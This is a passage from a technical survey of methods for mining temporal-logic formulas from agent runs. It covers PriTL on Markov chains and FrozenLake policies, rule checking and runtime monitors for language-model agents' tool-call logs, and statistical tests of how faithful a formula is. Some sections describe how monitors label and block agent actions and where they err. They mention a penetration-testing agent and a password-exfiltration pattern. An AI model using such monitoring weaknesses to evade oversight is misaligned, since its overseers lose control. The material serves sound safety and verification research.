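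PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, then computes the probability that each formula holds in each chain. The corridor needed only one equation, but a formula such as F(p ∧ F o) depends on the past, because reaching the office counts only after the pickup. PRISM translates the formula into a small automaton that tracks whether the pickup has happened, pairs each state of the chain with each state of the automaton, and solves the equations for the enlarged chain.

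PriTL compares the lowest probability among the positive chains with the highest among the negative ones. Suppose the two robots above are joined by another trained robot, which stays dry with probability 0.93, and another comparison robot, which does so with probability 0.40. The lowest positive value is 0.875 and the highest negative value is 0.625. The gap is 0.25, and the threshold goes halfway between them:

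(0.875 + 0.625)/2 = 0.75.

The result is P>0.75[G¬w]. Any threshold between 0.625 and 0.875 would separate these four robots, and Roy and colleagues chose the midpoint to reduce overfitting.

PriTL accepts a formula only if the gap exceeds a tolerance, which was 0.05 in the experiments. Roy and colleagues give an example in which a good robot fails to reach the office with probability 0.06, because it takes a longer and more slippery route, and two bad robots fail with probabilities 0 and 0.05. Without a tolerance, the search could return P>0.055[G¬o], which describes the good robot as the one more likely never to reach the office.

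If no single formula has a large enough gap, PriTL gives each remaining formula the threshold that classifies the most chains correctly and combines the results using Scarlet's set-cover method. When several formulas of minimal size work, it returns the one with the widest gap.

### Policies on a frozen lake

The main test used an eight-by-eight version of FrozenLake, the grid game with holes. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in the direction it chose, slides to one side, or slides to the other, each with probability one third. Two cells are camps, a and b, and h means that the agent is in a hole. The policies came from the algorithms in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023), which train an agent directly on a task written in LTL. Roy and colleagues therefore knew what each policy had learned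 to do. For each comparison, they used ten policies trained on one task and ten trained on less demanding tasks, either all on one task or five on each of two.

| Positive policies learned to | Negative policies learned to | Formula found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach a, avoid holes | reach a | P>0.76[G¬h] | 1.77 |
| reach a, avoid holes | reach a, or avoid holes | P>0.76[¬h U a] | 3.39 |
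| settle at a, avoid holes | reach a, avoid holes | P>0.49[F G a], P>0.49[G F a] | 4.93 |
| keep visiting and leaving a, avoid holes | settle at a, avoid holes | P>0.5[G F ¬a] | 3.9 |
| reach a and b, avoid holes | reach only one of them, avoid holes | P>0.5[F a] ∧ P>0.99[F b] | 24.1 |

Every formula describes a real difference between the two tasks. The last three leave out holes because the policies in both groups had learned to avoid them. In the second row, PriTL found a formula of size 3 that distinguishes the positive policies from both those that ignored the holes and those that ignored the camp.

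The thresholds can understate how reliably the trained agent behaves. Roy and colleagues kept only policies that achieved their own task with probability above 0.99, so the positive policies in the first row fall into a hole in fewer than 1 in 100 runs, although the formula alone might suggest up to a quarter. The threshold is 0.76 because it is the midpoint between the least safe positive policy and the safest negative one, which must have avoided holes with a probability of only about 0.52. Similarly, the positive policies in the last row reach both camps with probability above 0.99, despite the lower threshold for camp a.

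In the third row, PriTL returned two formulas because their gaps were equally wide. "Settles at the camp" and "keeps coming back to the camp" are different behaviors, but the negative policies showed neither. A negative policy that repeatedly left the camp and returned would have ruled out the second formula.

The test was also easy. The vocabulary contained only the three propositions that the tasks use, so in the first row PriTL chose among just 24 formulas. The ten policies trained on a task were snapshots of the learning algorithm, which Roy and colleagues checked every ten episodes, so the policies may have been much more alike than ten separately trained agents.

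### How the order of the camps got lost

In a second experiment, Roy and colleagues compared better and worse policies for the same task. They took snapshots during training and counted a policy as positive if it achieved the task with probability at least 0.95, and as negative if its probability was between 0.5 and 0.9. The samples contained 10 to 60 policies, half positive and half negative.

For the task "reach camp a, then camp b", written F(a ∧ F b), ten policies gave P>0.97[F b], which leaves out camp a. Larger samples gave

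P>0.94[F a] ∧ P>0.97[F b].

This mentions both camps but not their order, so a policy that always visited b first and never returned to b after visiting a would satisfy it.

PriTL could have returned the correct formula, F(a ∧ F b). Roy and colleagues sorted the policies by how reliably they achieved it, so its probability is at least 0.95 in every positive chain and below 0.9 in every negative one, which is a sufficient gap. PriTL probably missed it because of the order in which it searches formulas. F(a ∧ F b) and the conjunction that PriTL returned both have size 5, but the parts of the conjunction, F a and F b, have size 2, so PriTL could assemble it early. It then lowered the size limit to 4 and never reached F(a ∧ F b). More snapshots of the same kind would not necessarily help, because all the policies were learning to visit the camps in the same order. With policies trained to visit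 the camps in either order, PriTL would have to find a formula that specifies the order.

Sample size had a similar effect when the task was to keep returning to camp a forever and reach camp b at least once. With up to 40 policies, PriTL found only P>0.92[F b]. With 50 or more, it found P>0.92[G F a] ∧ P>0.95[F b], which covers the whole task. For "avoid holes until reaching camp a", it found P>0.9[G¬h] from every sample, which leaves out the camp. PriTL recovered the whole task from every sample only when the task was to keep returning forever to at least one of the camps. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of policies, with a jump where the formula became longer.

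### When the search finds nothing

Roy and colleagues also compared two versions of a protocol for signing contracts over a network. Parties A and B each hold n pairs of secrets, and a party is bound to the contract once the other knows both secrets in any of its pairs. Each party first receives one randomly chosen secret from each of the other's pairs, and then they send each other all the secrets bit by bit. In the original version, A sends the next bit of every secret before B does the same. B therefore always learns both secrets in a pair first and could quit with an advantage, according to *Probabilistic Contract Signing Protocol*, a case study on PRISM's website. In the second version, the parties switch turns after sending the next bit of half their secrets.

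PriTL found the formula P>p[¬kA U kB] for the original version, where kA means that A knows a pair of B's secrets and kB that B knows a pair of A's. The formula means that B completes a pair before A with probability above p. In the second version, B fails to complete a pair at its first chance only if the random phase gave it the wrong secret from every pair, which has probability 2^−n. A then completes a pair first unless it also got the wrong secret from every pair, in which case B does. B's probability of being first is therefore 1 − 2^−n + 4^−n.

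| Pairs | B first, original | B first, second version | Gap | Midpoint | Reported threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.875 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.813 | 0.188 | 0.906 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.891 | 0.109 | 0.945 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.971 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.970 | 0.030 | 0.985 | none |

Roy and colleagues report this formula for up to five pairs but list only four thresholds, which match one to four pairs. At five pairs the gap is below the tolerance of 0.05, so PriTL could not have returned the formula. They report that it found no formula for six or seven pairs. Because the search is exhaustive, this means that no single formula of up to size 6, with operators nested at most two deep, has a gap above 0.05. Roy and colleagues describe such a result as confirming that there is no key difference. However, the two versions still differ by about 1.5 percentage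 points at six pairs, which could matter if the contracts were valuable enough.

### The need for a model

PriTL needs the chain, which a file of recorded runs does not contain. The chain can be built for FrozenLake because the rules of the game give the environment's probabilities, and Shao and Kwiatkowska's policies are tables with an entry for each situation. Together, the 20 chains in each comparison had only 900 to 3,200 states. In the last comparison, PriTL skipped 93% of the possible formulas, but computing probabilities still took almost all of the 24 seconds.

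One can build a chain from a neural network if the environment is simple enough. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) does this for a network that schedules repairs for three bridges. The program starts from the initial state, gets the network's action, adds every state that could follow and repeats this for the new states. The resulting chain had 27,856 states and gave a 3.55% probability that a bridge fails within 20 years. Gross wrote the formulas by hand and invented some of the rates at which the bridges deteriorate. The method also requires a finite set of states and actions and a policy without memory.

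Gross's program takes a single action from the network in each state, which is a serious simplification for a policy that randomises. If a robot chooses the dry route with probability 0.95 at each of ten junctions, it stays dry throughout with probability 0.60, but a chain built from only its most likely actions gives a probability of 1. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) compares this simplification with a chain built from the policy's action probabilities, which gives the precise result.

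Without a model of the environment, an analyst can estimate a Markov chain from the runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) does this for language-model agents by grouping similar steps into states and counting how often one state follows another. On synthetic traces, the estimated chain predicted the probability of success within a given number of steps with an error of at most 0.053, which is about the smallest gap that counts as a real difference in PriTL. These traces came from Markov chains, and real agents may not behave like Markov chains. In another test, the next step depended on the last two states instead of one. A check of when runs succeed did not detect this in any of 15 sets of traces, while a check of whether the earlier state still mattered detected it in all of them. A chain can therefore predict the timing of success correctly and still misrepresent the order of events,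 which is what a temporal formula describes.

A simpler alternative is to count the runs that satisfy each formula, as in the satisfaction rates of the StarCraft II study. If the true probability is 0.9, a sample of 1,000 runs usually gives an estimate within 2 percentage points, and a sample of 100 within 6. Counting needs no Markov assumption, but in a search over thousands of formulas, some will show a gap by chance. It also cannot establish that an agent keeps returning to a camp forever. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) points out that finite traces do not directly show whether an agent achieves a goal with no time limit.

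The probability depends on both the agent and its environment, however the analyst obtains it. If someone dries the corridor, the parcel robot will satisfy G¬w more often with the same policy. The probability also does not identify which runs go wrong. Suppose one robot skids at random in 5% of its runs, and another drives through the puddle whenever its battery is low, which happens in 5% of its runs. Both satisfy G¬w with probability 0.95.

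## How are language models used, as miners and as the agents being described?

The methods so far rely on a program to compute each proposition from the raw record. This is easy when the record contains a robot's coordinates, but harder when the agent is a large language model, because most of the record is then text: messages, commands and the output of programs the agent ran. Researchers also use language models to help describe agents, including agents that are language models. A language model can label each step of a log with propositions, suggest formulas for a program to check exactly, or translate a finished formula into English. An exact check catches only some of the errors that language models introduce.

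### From tool calls to a trace

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it call *tools*, which are programs for tasks such as searching a database or editing a file. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, record each call as a name, arguments, a result and a position in the run. Suppose a coding agent changes two files, runs the tests, changes a file again and declares the task done. With the propositions e (the agent edits code), t (it runs the tests) and d (it declares the task done), the log becomes the trace [e, e, t, e, d]. Two rules about it sound alike:

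- ¬d U t: the agent is not done until it has run the tests.
- G(e → F t): every edit is later tested.

The run satisfies ¬d U t, because the agent runs the tests at step 3 before finishing at step 5. It violates G(e → F t), because no test follows the edit at step 4. An engineer needs the second rule to check whether the agent tested the code it delivered.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) checks such rules by *progression*. After each step, a program rewrites the formula into the condition that the rest of the run must satisfy.

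| Step | Event | What remains of ¬d U t | What remains of G(e → F t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | edit | ¬d U t | F t ∧ G(e → F t) |
| 2 | edit | ¬d U t | F t ∧ G(e → F t) |
| 3 | test | true | G(e → F t) |
| 4 | edit | true | F t ∧ G(e → F t) |
| 5 | done | true | F t ∧ G(e → F t) |

F t is still unmet after the last step, so the formula is false on this finite trace. Alamdari and colleagues use a version of LTL for systems that may still be running, which would return "not violated or satisfied yet" here because the agent could still run the tests. Elkoussy and Perez therefore check rules of this kind only after the run has ended. The rule G(e → (¬d U t)) means that after every edit the agent is not done until it runs the tests. It fails as soon as the agent declares itself done at step 5, so a monitor could block that call.

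The propositions above don't include a call's arguments or results. If the agent edits two files and tests only one of them, the trace [e, e, t, d] still satisfies G(e → F t). In Elkoussy and Perez's language, formulas can range over values that occur in the log, so a rule can require, for every file x, that a test of x follows each edit of x. The program lists the files in the log and checks the rule once for each. The proposition t is also true whether the tests pass or fail, unless somebody defines it by the result of the call.

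### Labelling steps with a language model

A program can tell from a tool's name that "the agent ran the tests", but deciding whether "the agent greeted the customer warmly" takes judgement. Alamdari and colleagues use a language model for these judgements and progression for the temporal part. They tested the combination, called TRAC, on logs of language-model agents in three simulated environments, where the agents delivered packages by truck, cooked meals and carried out science experiments.

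Six models labelled which propositions were true, with accuracy between 0.87 and 0.99 in the cooking and science environments but only 0.77 to 0.79 for the trucks. A larger model did not help with the trucks, where Qwen-7B, the smallest, scored 0.77 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.78. Alamdari and colleagues could measure accuracy because each environment has a program that computes the true propositions from its internal state. An ordinary text log has no such program, so somebody would have to label a sample by hand to check the labels.

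Even rare labelling errors matter in long runs. If a labeller is right about a proposition at 98% of steps, with independent errors, an agent that never does something forbidden over 50 steps would appear clean in only about 36% of its runs (0.98⁵⁰). At 78% accuracy, a clean run of 10 steps would appear clean about 8% of the time. TRAC has a variant that restarts after each violation, so an analyst can count how often a rule seems to fail instead of relying on a single verdict.

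The alternative is to use a language model as a judge, showing it the whole log and asking whether the agent broke the rule. TRAC was more accurate than these judges in all three environments, even with small models as labellers. TRAC's own checker produced the correct answers from perfect labels, so only labelling errors could lower TRAC's accuracy. Giving the judges the correct propositions did not reliably help them, which suggests that they mainly struggled with the order of events.

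A test on artificial logs supports this. For the pattern "A happens, and B happens at some later step", smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart, and fell to near chance at larger distances. The larger models handled this pattern but lost accuracy on a formula with 16 alternative sequences of events. The models Alamdari and colleagues list date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. A progression program applies the formula correctly at any distance and takes very little compute.

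In TRAC, people supply the vocabulary, whereas *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) has a language model invent it. This system is unrelated to the constrained search tool of the same name. The model reads the logs of several runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the responses of the computer it works on. It merges categories that mean nearly the same thing, then labels every step of each run with a pair of categories, such as "check privileges" and "found exploitable privileges".

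This removes the manual work of choosing features, which took considerable effort in the StarCraft II study. However, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report no error rate for the labels. They also used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, as agent and labeller, so if it misinterprets a command's output while acting, it may make the same mistake while labelling.

### Proposing formulas for an exact check

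An analyst could ask a language model for a few dozen plausible formulas instead of listing every formula up to a given size, as an exact search does. A program could then test each one on every trace in a fraction of a second.

*LogicGuard* (2025) uses part of this design and tests it on household tasks and the search for a diamond in the video game Minecraft. A language model reads the propositions recorded during a failed run and proposes LTL rules to prevent the failure. Software turns each rule into an automaton, which checks the agent's later actions against the rule. A miner would instead check whether the rule fits the agent's runs. A rule can prevent failures without describing anything the agent habitually does.

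An older system has the whole loop of proposing and testing, but starts from a person's request. Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh (2022), in *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, take a sentence such as "turn on the lamp and pick up the cube". Language models match its phrases to propositions and operators. The model for propositions was right for 93% of the phrases in a validation set. A program then lists the formulas that these parts allow, nine in this case. The user confirms that the lamp has to come first, which leaves three, and a demonstration selects

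F[0,15](lamp on ∧ F[0,10](robot holds cube)).

The method also needs negative examples, which it creates by truncating the demonstration. If an earlier stopping point had been good enough, the user would presumably have stopped there. The same loop could work on an agent's log, but a log of several hundred calls doesn't narrow the choice to a handful of propositions the way a short request does.

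The exact check catches a proposed formula that is false of the traces. If a language model reads the coding agent's log and suggests that every edit is later tested, the check will reject the formula because no test follows the edit at step 4. But the check uses only the labels. If the agent compiles its code after the last edit and the labeller records this as a test, the trace becomes [e, e, t, e, t, d] and the check wrongly confirms the formula. Alamdari and colleagues' proof that TRAC's verdicts are correct therefore assumes a perfect labeller.

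The MaxSAT method tolerates a small share of misclassified traces, which helps against scattered labelling mistakes. It doesn't help if the labeller labels compiling as testing in every run, because the false formula then fits all the traces. The only remedy is to compare a sample of labels with the original log. Checking formulas against traces also can't supply formulas that the language model failed to propose. A model trained on many guides to good programming will probably propose the rules that coding agents are supposed to follow, and may miss a habit nobody has written about.

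### Translation between English and logic

Most published work that combines language models with temporal logic uses the models to translate a person's requirements into formulas. This differs from mining because a requirement describes what somebody wants, so even a perfect translation contains no information about what the agent did.

Translation accuracy varies widely with the formal language and the test. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic that extends LTL to express what groups of agents can guarantee. Experts wrote 1,100 pairs of sentences and formulas. The best model trained on these data gave a formula with the right meaning for 84% of test sentences, and the best commercial model, which saw only a few examples, did so for 86%. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026),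 a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language had the right meaning. *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis, 2026) generates rules for voting, trading and debating agents in another logic, and estimates how much work a person would need to do to correct the rules.

Some sentences have more than one correct translation. "Every agent can prevent a breach" may mean that each agent can prevent some breach, possibly a different one for each, or that every agent can prevent the same one. Aruta and colleagues accept both formulas. They also used language models to grade the translations and compared the grades with those of human experts. The strongest commercial models were the least reliable graders, because they rejected many faithful translations that were worded differently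 from the reference.

A mined formula needs to be translated from logic into English. When TRAC predicts a violation, it translates the unfinished part of the formula into English and adds it to the agent's instructions as a warning. Alamdari and colleagues report fewer violations with such interventions, but they don't report how often the English matches the formula. Accuracy figures for translation in the other direction, from English into logic, can't be used instead because the errors may differ.

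Translations into English can easily go wrong, as the editing rules show. "Until" in LTL requires the second condition to happen eventually, so the trace [e, e], in which the agent crashes after two edits, violates ¬d U t. But "the agent is not done until it has run the tests" sounds true of that trace, because the agent never declares itself done. A more exact translation would be "the agent runs the tests at some point, and does not declare itself done before then". A program could build such sentences from a fixed phrase for each operator, which would avoid the risk of a language model losing the distinction. The sentences would be clumsy for long formulas, and people might still misread them.

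### Languages for rules about tool calls

Several temporal languages now exist for tool-call logs, and people normally write the rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose language is built around the words "before", "after", "for all" and "exists". One example rule requires a customer service agent to look up a user's identity before it opens an order. The lookup must have succeeded, and the order must exist and belong to that user. A logic solver checks each call while the language model is still generating it, and the model has to try again if the call would break a rule.

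On simulated retail and airline tasks, Kamath and colleagues' system, which blocks every call that breaks a rule, raised the share of compliant runs from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 100% follows from this design and doesn't show that the rules were the right ones. Developers write the rules by hand, although Kamath and colleagues also show that strong language models can translate an English policy into the system's rule language.

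Elkoussy and Perez come slightly closer to learning their rules. In their benchmark, a program carries out each task correctly, and the system derives rules about the order, number and arguments of the calls from that one reference run. An agent's score is the weighted share of the rules it follows. All seven models tested had their lowest pass rate on rules about the overall order of calls. But these rules describe the ideal run, and the system doesn't use the agent's own runs to choose them.

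*Soteria* (2026) likewise checks an agent against a given set of specifications and a precondition for each tool. In Dantas and colleagues' scheme for organising the field, specifications come from human requirements, and a system then verifies or enforces them. Mining would instead start from the logs.

### Automata from agents' logs

Researchers who mine the logs of language-model agents usually produce a diagram of states and transitions. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built such diagrams from 12 public collections of agent runs, on tasks including software repair, web browsing and customer service. They used fixed rules instead of a language model to turn each message into an activity. They checked first for a tool name, then for a tag that marks an action, then for a command in a code block. If a message had none of these, the activity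 was just its sender and type.

Cho and colleagues' method creates one state for each activity plus a starting state, and draws an arrow wherever one activity followed another in the logs. It then drops most arrows that occurred only once. The 12 diagrams have 7 to 43 states, and nearly all of them permit practically all the steps in held-out runs. They also reject at least 99.9% of runs with shuffled steps in the collections where the researchers tested this.

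Like the Markov chains estimated from runs, such a diagram can misrepresent the order of events, because each state records only the last activity. Suppose the coding agent's run [e, e, t, e, d] occurs many times in a log. The diagram has arrows from the start to "edit", from "edit" to itself, to "test" and to "done", and from "test" back to "edit", so it allows the run [e, d], in which the agent never tests. The formula ¬d U t is true of every recorded run but false of this one.

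On one collection of customer service tasks, a single diagram built from the runs of four language models permitted every step each model took. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and instructions shape these diagrams more than the choice of model does. If so, a diagram mainly describes the agent's surroundings, much as the presence of an enemy command centre did in StarCraft II. The frequencies of the arrows are more informative. Given one failing and one successful run, features based on these frequencies identified the failing one up to 94% of the time.

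Cho and colleagues also calculate how many runs such a diagram needs. To have a 95% chance of seeing all 51 transitions of a software-repair agent at least once, if each occurs in at least 1% of runs, one needs

ln(51/0.05)/0.01 ≈ 693 runs.

Reading that many runs by hand would take weeks, and the guarantee still doesn't cover anything the agent does in fewer than 1 run in 100.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use a learning algorithm that merges two states only if similar behaviour follows them. With enough runs, it could distinguish an edit made before any test from one made after a test. They applied it to an agent that tries to gain full control of deliberately vulnerable computers, a standard exercise in security testing. The agent ran 20 times on each of 12 machines. On one machine, after discovering that it could run any command as administrator, the agent did so immediately in 30% of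 cases and kept exploring in the rest. With about 20 observations, that percentage has a standard error of about 10 points.

They also used the learned chains to guide smaller language models. One of these took control in 1 of 60 attempts on its own and in 23 of 60 with a hint from the chain at each step. This suggests the chains capture something useful. However, the hints also included recorded commands and a safeguard against repetition, so the gain doesn't measure the accuracy of the labels. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues plan to check properties of the chains with probabilistic model checking. PriTL takes chains as input, so it could in principle search them for a formula that separates two agents.

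*Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) extracts a workflow diagram from an agent's runs and then sorts the final answers into clusters. In an example about access control, the two main clusters contain 58 and 37 answers. A language model names each cluster after seeing three samples from it, and it called the larger one "Allow unless both unauthorized and untrusted". The name might not hold for the 55 answers the model didn't see, even though it reads like a rule that the agent follows. A program could check the rule if it were written as a formula.

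### Rules and formulas from agents' logs

Temporal formulas mined from tool-call logs appear to be rare. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) learns logical rules from the runs of language-model agents, but the rules concern single events. It starts from expert-written safety rules and a set of runs that people have marked as safe or unsafe. It collects the runs that the rules misclassify and looks for propositions that distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. It then tries small changes to the rules and keeps the best change if it improves the score. For example, a rule against destructive commands might gain an exception for temporary files.

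With 291 runs and 16 to 24 propositions per domain, the final rules reached F1 scores of 0.98 for agents that run code and 0.93 for simulated robots. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of unsafe runs that raise an alarm.) Ma and colleagues note that danger often lies in a combination of individually harmless actions, such as reading a password file and then contacting an outside server. In LTL this is F(r ∧ F c), where r is the reading and c is the contact. A rule about single events can express this sequence only if somebody has already written a proposition that refers to earlier calls.

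Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence over Time*, mine temporal logic formulas from language models, but the formulas describe the model's confidence while it reasons. For each step of an answer, they average the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (words or word fragments) it produced, which gives a confidence signal for the answer. They then search for STL formulas that separate the signals of correct answers from those of incorrect ones. The search starts from templates such as G[a,b](s ≥ c), where s is the confidence, and combines the best formulas.

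Across four sets of reasoning problems, the formulas for incorrect answers had more in common than those for correct ones. The best thresholds varied a lot from question to question, so Mao and colleagues trained a second network to set them for each question. This improved the predictions, but a reader of the formula now needs that network to know what level of confidence counts as low.

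## Does the formula faithfully summarise what the agent does?

A formula can fit every recorded run and still be a poor summary of the agent. A faithful one passes four tests:

- *Truth*: it is true of new runs recorded under the same conditions.
- *Specificity*: it is false of other agents that training might plausibly have produced.
- *Coverage*: it includes the behaviour that matters.
- *Stability*: it stays true when the starting conditions change.

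Suppose the trained parcel robot always picks up the parcel and drives to the office by the shortest route, which happens to be dry. The distance to the office varies from run to run. A rival robot drives the same routes without picking up the parcel. Later a burst pipe floods the shortest route, and the trained robot drives through the water.

| Formula | True of new runs | False of the rival | Covers the delivery | True after the flood |
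|---|---|---|---|---|
| F o | yes | no | no | yes |
| G¬w | yes | no | no | no |
| F(p ∧ X X o) | no | yes | yes | no |
| F(p ∧ F o) ∧ G¬w | yes | yes | yes | no |

Without its second half, the last formula would pass all four tests, but a caretaker could no longer learn from it whether the robot gets wet. Coverage depends on what the reader needs, so a program can't compute it from the traces alone.

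Specificity depends on the choice of rivals. A random agent is easy to rule out, which is how the methods tested alongside TLNet reached almost equal accuracy with very different formulas. PriTL, the tool by Roy and colleagues, sets a harder test by comparing trained policies with one another. Even with good rivals, there may be more than one formula to choose from, since one sample can have several shortest separating formulas.

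### Testing a formula on fresh runs

Truth is the easiest of the four to measure. Suppose an analyst settles on a formula, then records 500 new runs, and the formula is true of all of them. If the agent really violated it in a share v of runs, the probability of this result would be (1 − v)^500. At v = 0.6% that is about 5%, so the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.6%. Roy and Huang prove the general bound. After n runs without a violation, with confidence 1 − δ,

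v ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

If none of n runs violates the formula, the upper bound on the violation rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n, because ln(1/0.05) is about 3. The 100 games that Sequeira and colleagues set aside for each StarCraft II agent could have supported a bound of 3% at best. With 500 runs, a single violation raises the bound from 0.6% to about 0.95%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that future runs come from the same distribution. It also assumes that the analyst chose the formula before seeing the runs, which is false if the same runs were used to search for it. Suppose the search considers 7,000 candidates, each true of 99% of the agent's runs. The probability that a given candidate is true of all 500 recorded runs is 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. About 46 of the 7,000 will therefore have a perfect record despite a violation rate of 1%. The search reports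 one of these candidates, whose perfect record is mostly due to luck.

Recording fresh runs solves the problem. If that is too expensive, the analyst can correct for the number of candidates. The probability that at least one of N formulas with violation rate v passes n runs is at most N(1 − v)^n, which gives the weaker bound

v ≤ ln(N/δ)/n.

With 7,000 candidates and 500 runs, this is 2.4%, and bringing it back down to 0.6% takes about 2,000 runs. If an analyst finds a violation in the fresh runs, repairs the formula and tests it on the same runs, those runs have also become search data.

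Rare behaviour can escape either kind of test. If the robot does something once in 10,000 runs, the probability of seeing it in 500 runs is 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires ln(20)/0.0001, or about 30,000 runs. A fleet that makes 100,000 deliveries a year would do it about ten times a year.

### Rules that hold because nothing triggers them

The formula G(p → F o) means that whenever the robot picks up the parcel, it reaches the office at that step or later. A robot that never picks up the parcel satisfies the formula in every run. *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime* (Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues, 2024) separates such cases from real successes. For a rule of the form "always, if A then B", its program records whether and when A becomes true and triggers the rule, and when the agent then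 completes B.

They trained an agent on a small treasure hunt in which it has to collect a key, open a door and reach a chest. They wrote the rule G(key → F open door) by hand and checked it on runs from successive stages of training. At iteration 20, the rule was true of 5 of the 25 runs they examined, a satisfaction rate of 20%. In four of those five, the rule held only because the agent never reached the key. The agent reached the key in the other 21 runs but opened the door in only one of them. By iteration 40, the agent completed the sequence in 11 of 25 runs.

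The same check works for mined formulas, and it changes the statistics above. If only 20 of 500 fresh runs trigger a rule and it holds in all 20, the violation rate among triggered runs could still be as high as 15%.

Averages over successful runs can mislead in a similar way. At iteration 32, the agent reached the chest earlier on average than it opened the door, even though the chest is behind the door. This happened because only two of 100 runs reached the chest, both fairly quickly, while many slower runs opened the door and raised the average time for that step.

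### Training a policy for each formula

Scoring a formula by how many runs satisfy it favours vague formulas, because one that joins all the propositions with "or" is true of nearly every run. *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas, 2023) calls these "catch-all" explanations and proposes a different test, which is to train a new policy to satisfy the candidate formula and compare its choices with the agent's. If the formula leaves out something that shapes the agent's behaviour, the new policy gets no reward for it in training, and the two policies should act differently. The test mainly checks whether the formula leaves anything out, and it requires the agent's action probabilities in any state the analyst chooses, which recorded runs don't contain.

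The comparison uses the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over randomly sampled states. Each state's weight is proportional to

1 − H/H_max,

where H is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities there and H_max is the largest possible entropy. States in which the agent strongly prefers one action therefore count most.

Suppose that at a junction the parcel robot takes a dry corridor with probability 0.95 and a wet one with probability 0.05. The entropy is 0.199 nats out of a maximum of 0.693, so the weight is 0.71 before scaling. A junction where the robot takes either corridor with probability 0.5 gets a weight of zero. Now suppose a policy trained on F(p ∧ F o) ∧ G¬w takes the dry corridor with probability 0.9. Its divergence from the robot at the first junction is

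0.9 ln(0.9/0.95) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) ≈ 0.02.

A policy trained only on F(p ∧ F o) might take either corridor with probability 0.5, which would give a divergence of 0.83. The formula that mentions the water does better in this comparison.

Since every candidate formula requires new training, Yuasa and colleagues search only part of the space. All their formulas have the outline later used for TLNet, with a task under F and a constraint under G. The search starts from a random formula, evaluates every formula that differs from it in one respect (such as whether a proposition has a ¬ in front), and moves to the best. In a capture-the-flag game with 640 possible formulas, each search evaluated 42 to 73 of them and trained three policies for each. Two of the ten searches found the formula on which the agent had been trained, and that formula had the lowest divergence of the ten results. Three of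 eight searches succeeded in a car-parking task, and six of eight did in a robot navigation task, according to the published table for the latter.

In the parking and navigation tasks, the correct formula had a reported divergence of 0.00. Independent training runs rarely produce identical neural networks, so the search may have recreated the agent by training on the same formula with the same random seed. If so, these tests were easier than they would be for an agent whose training is unknown.

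One agent was closer to the realistic case. Its reward depended on the distance to a goal and on reaching the goal or a hazard, so no candidate formula had produced it. The best result was

F(at goal ∨ ¬at vase) ∧ G¬in hazard.

The constraint is informative, because the agent had learned to avoid hazards. But the task is satisfied once the robot spends a single step away from the vase, which almost any robot would do. Yuasa and colleagues consider it reasonable, since the agent reached the goal in only about 60% of runs and sometimes hit the vase, and their method can't leave a proposition out. Five other searches returned a formula meaning that the robot is away from the goal at some point, and is never in a hazard and at the vase at the same time. Almost any robot would satisfy that too. Its divergence was 3.0504 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 3.0501 × 10⁻⁴ for the winning formula, so the measure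 barely separated a partly informative formula from an almost uninformative one.

Different policies can also satisfy the same formula equally well. If two dry corridors lead to the office, the agent may prefer the left one and the policy trained on the formula may prefer the right one. The divergence between them will then be large, even though the formula describes both. To reduce this problem, the method trains several policies per formula and favours one that doesn't commit to a single option when several would satisfy the formula. The method also assumes that the agent is nearly optimal, but the StarCraft II agent, for example, was not.

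### Searching for counterexamples

A program can search for a violation of the formula, rather than wait for one, and use it to improve the formula. *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (Ghosh and Neider, 2020) does this for recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. The paper's networks accept or reject sequences instead of acting in an environment, so the program can test them on any sequence.

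The method, LEXR, alternates between two steps. A SAT-based search proposes the smallest formula that agrees with all the counterexamples so far. A second program then draws random sequences and checks whether the formula and the network classify each one the same way. If they disagree on a sequence, it goes back to the search as a new counterexample. If the program finds no disagreement, the loop ends.

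Testing one formula after another raises the same problem as testing 7,000 at once, because a bad formula may eventually get through by luck. LEXR therefore uses more sequences for each new proposal. The i-th formula has to pass

(i ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε

tests, rounded up, where ε is the tolerated error rate. With ε and δ both 0.05, the first formula faces 74 tests, the second 88 and the tenth 199. The probability of accepting a bad formula is then at most δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second and so on, which adds up to no more than δ however long the loop runs.

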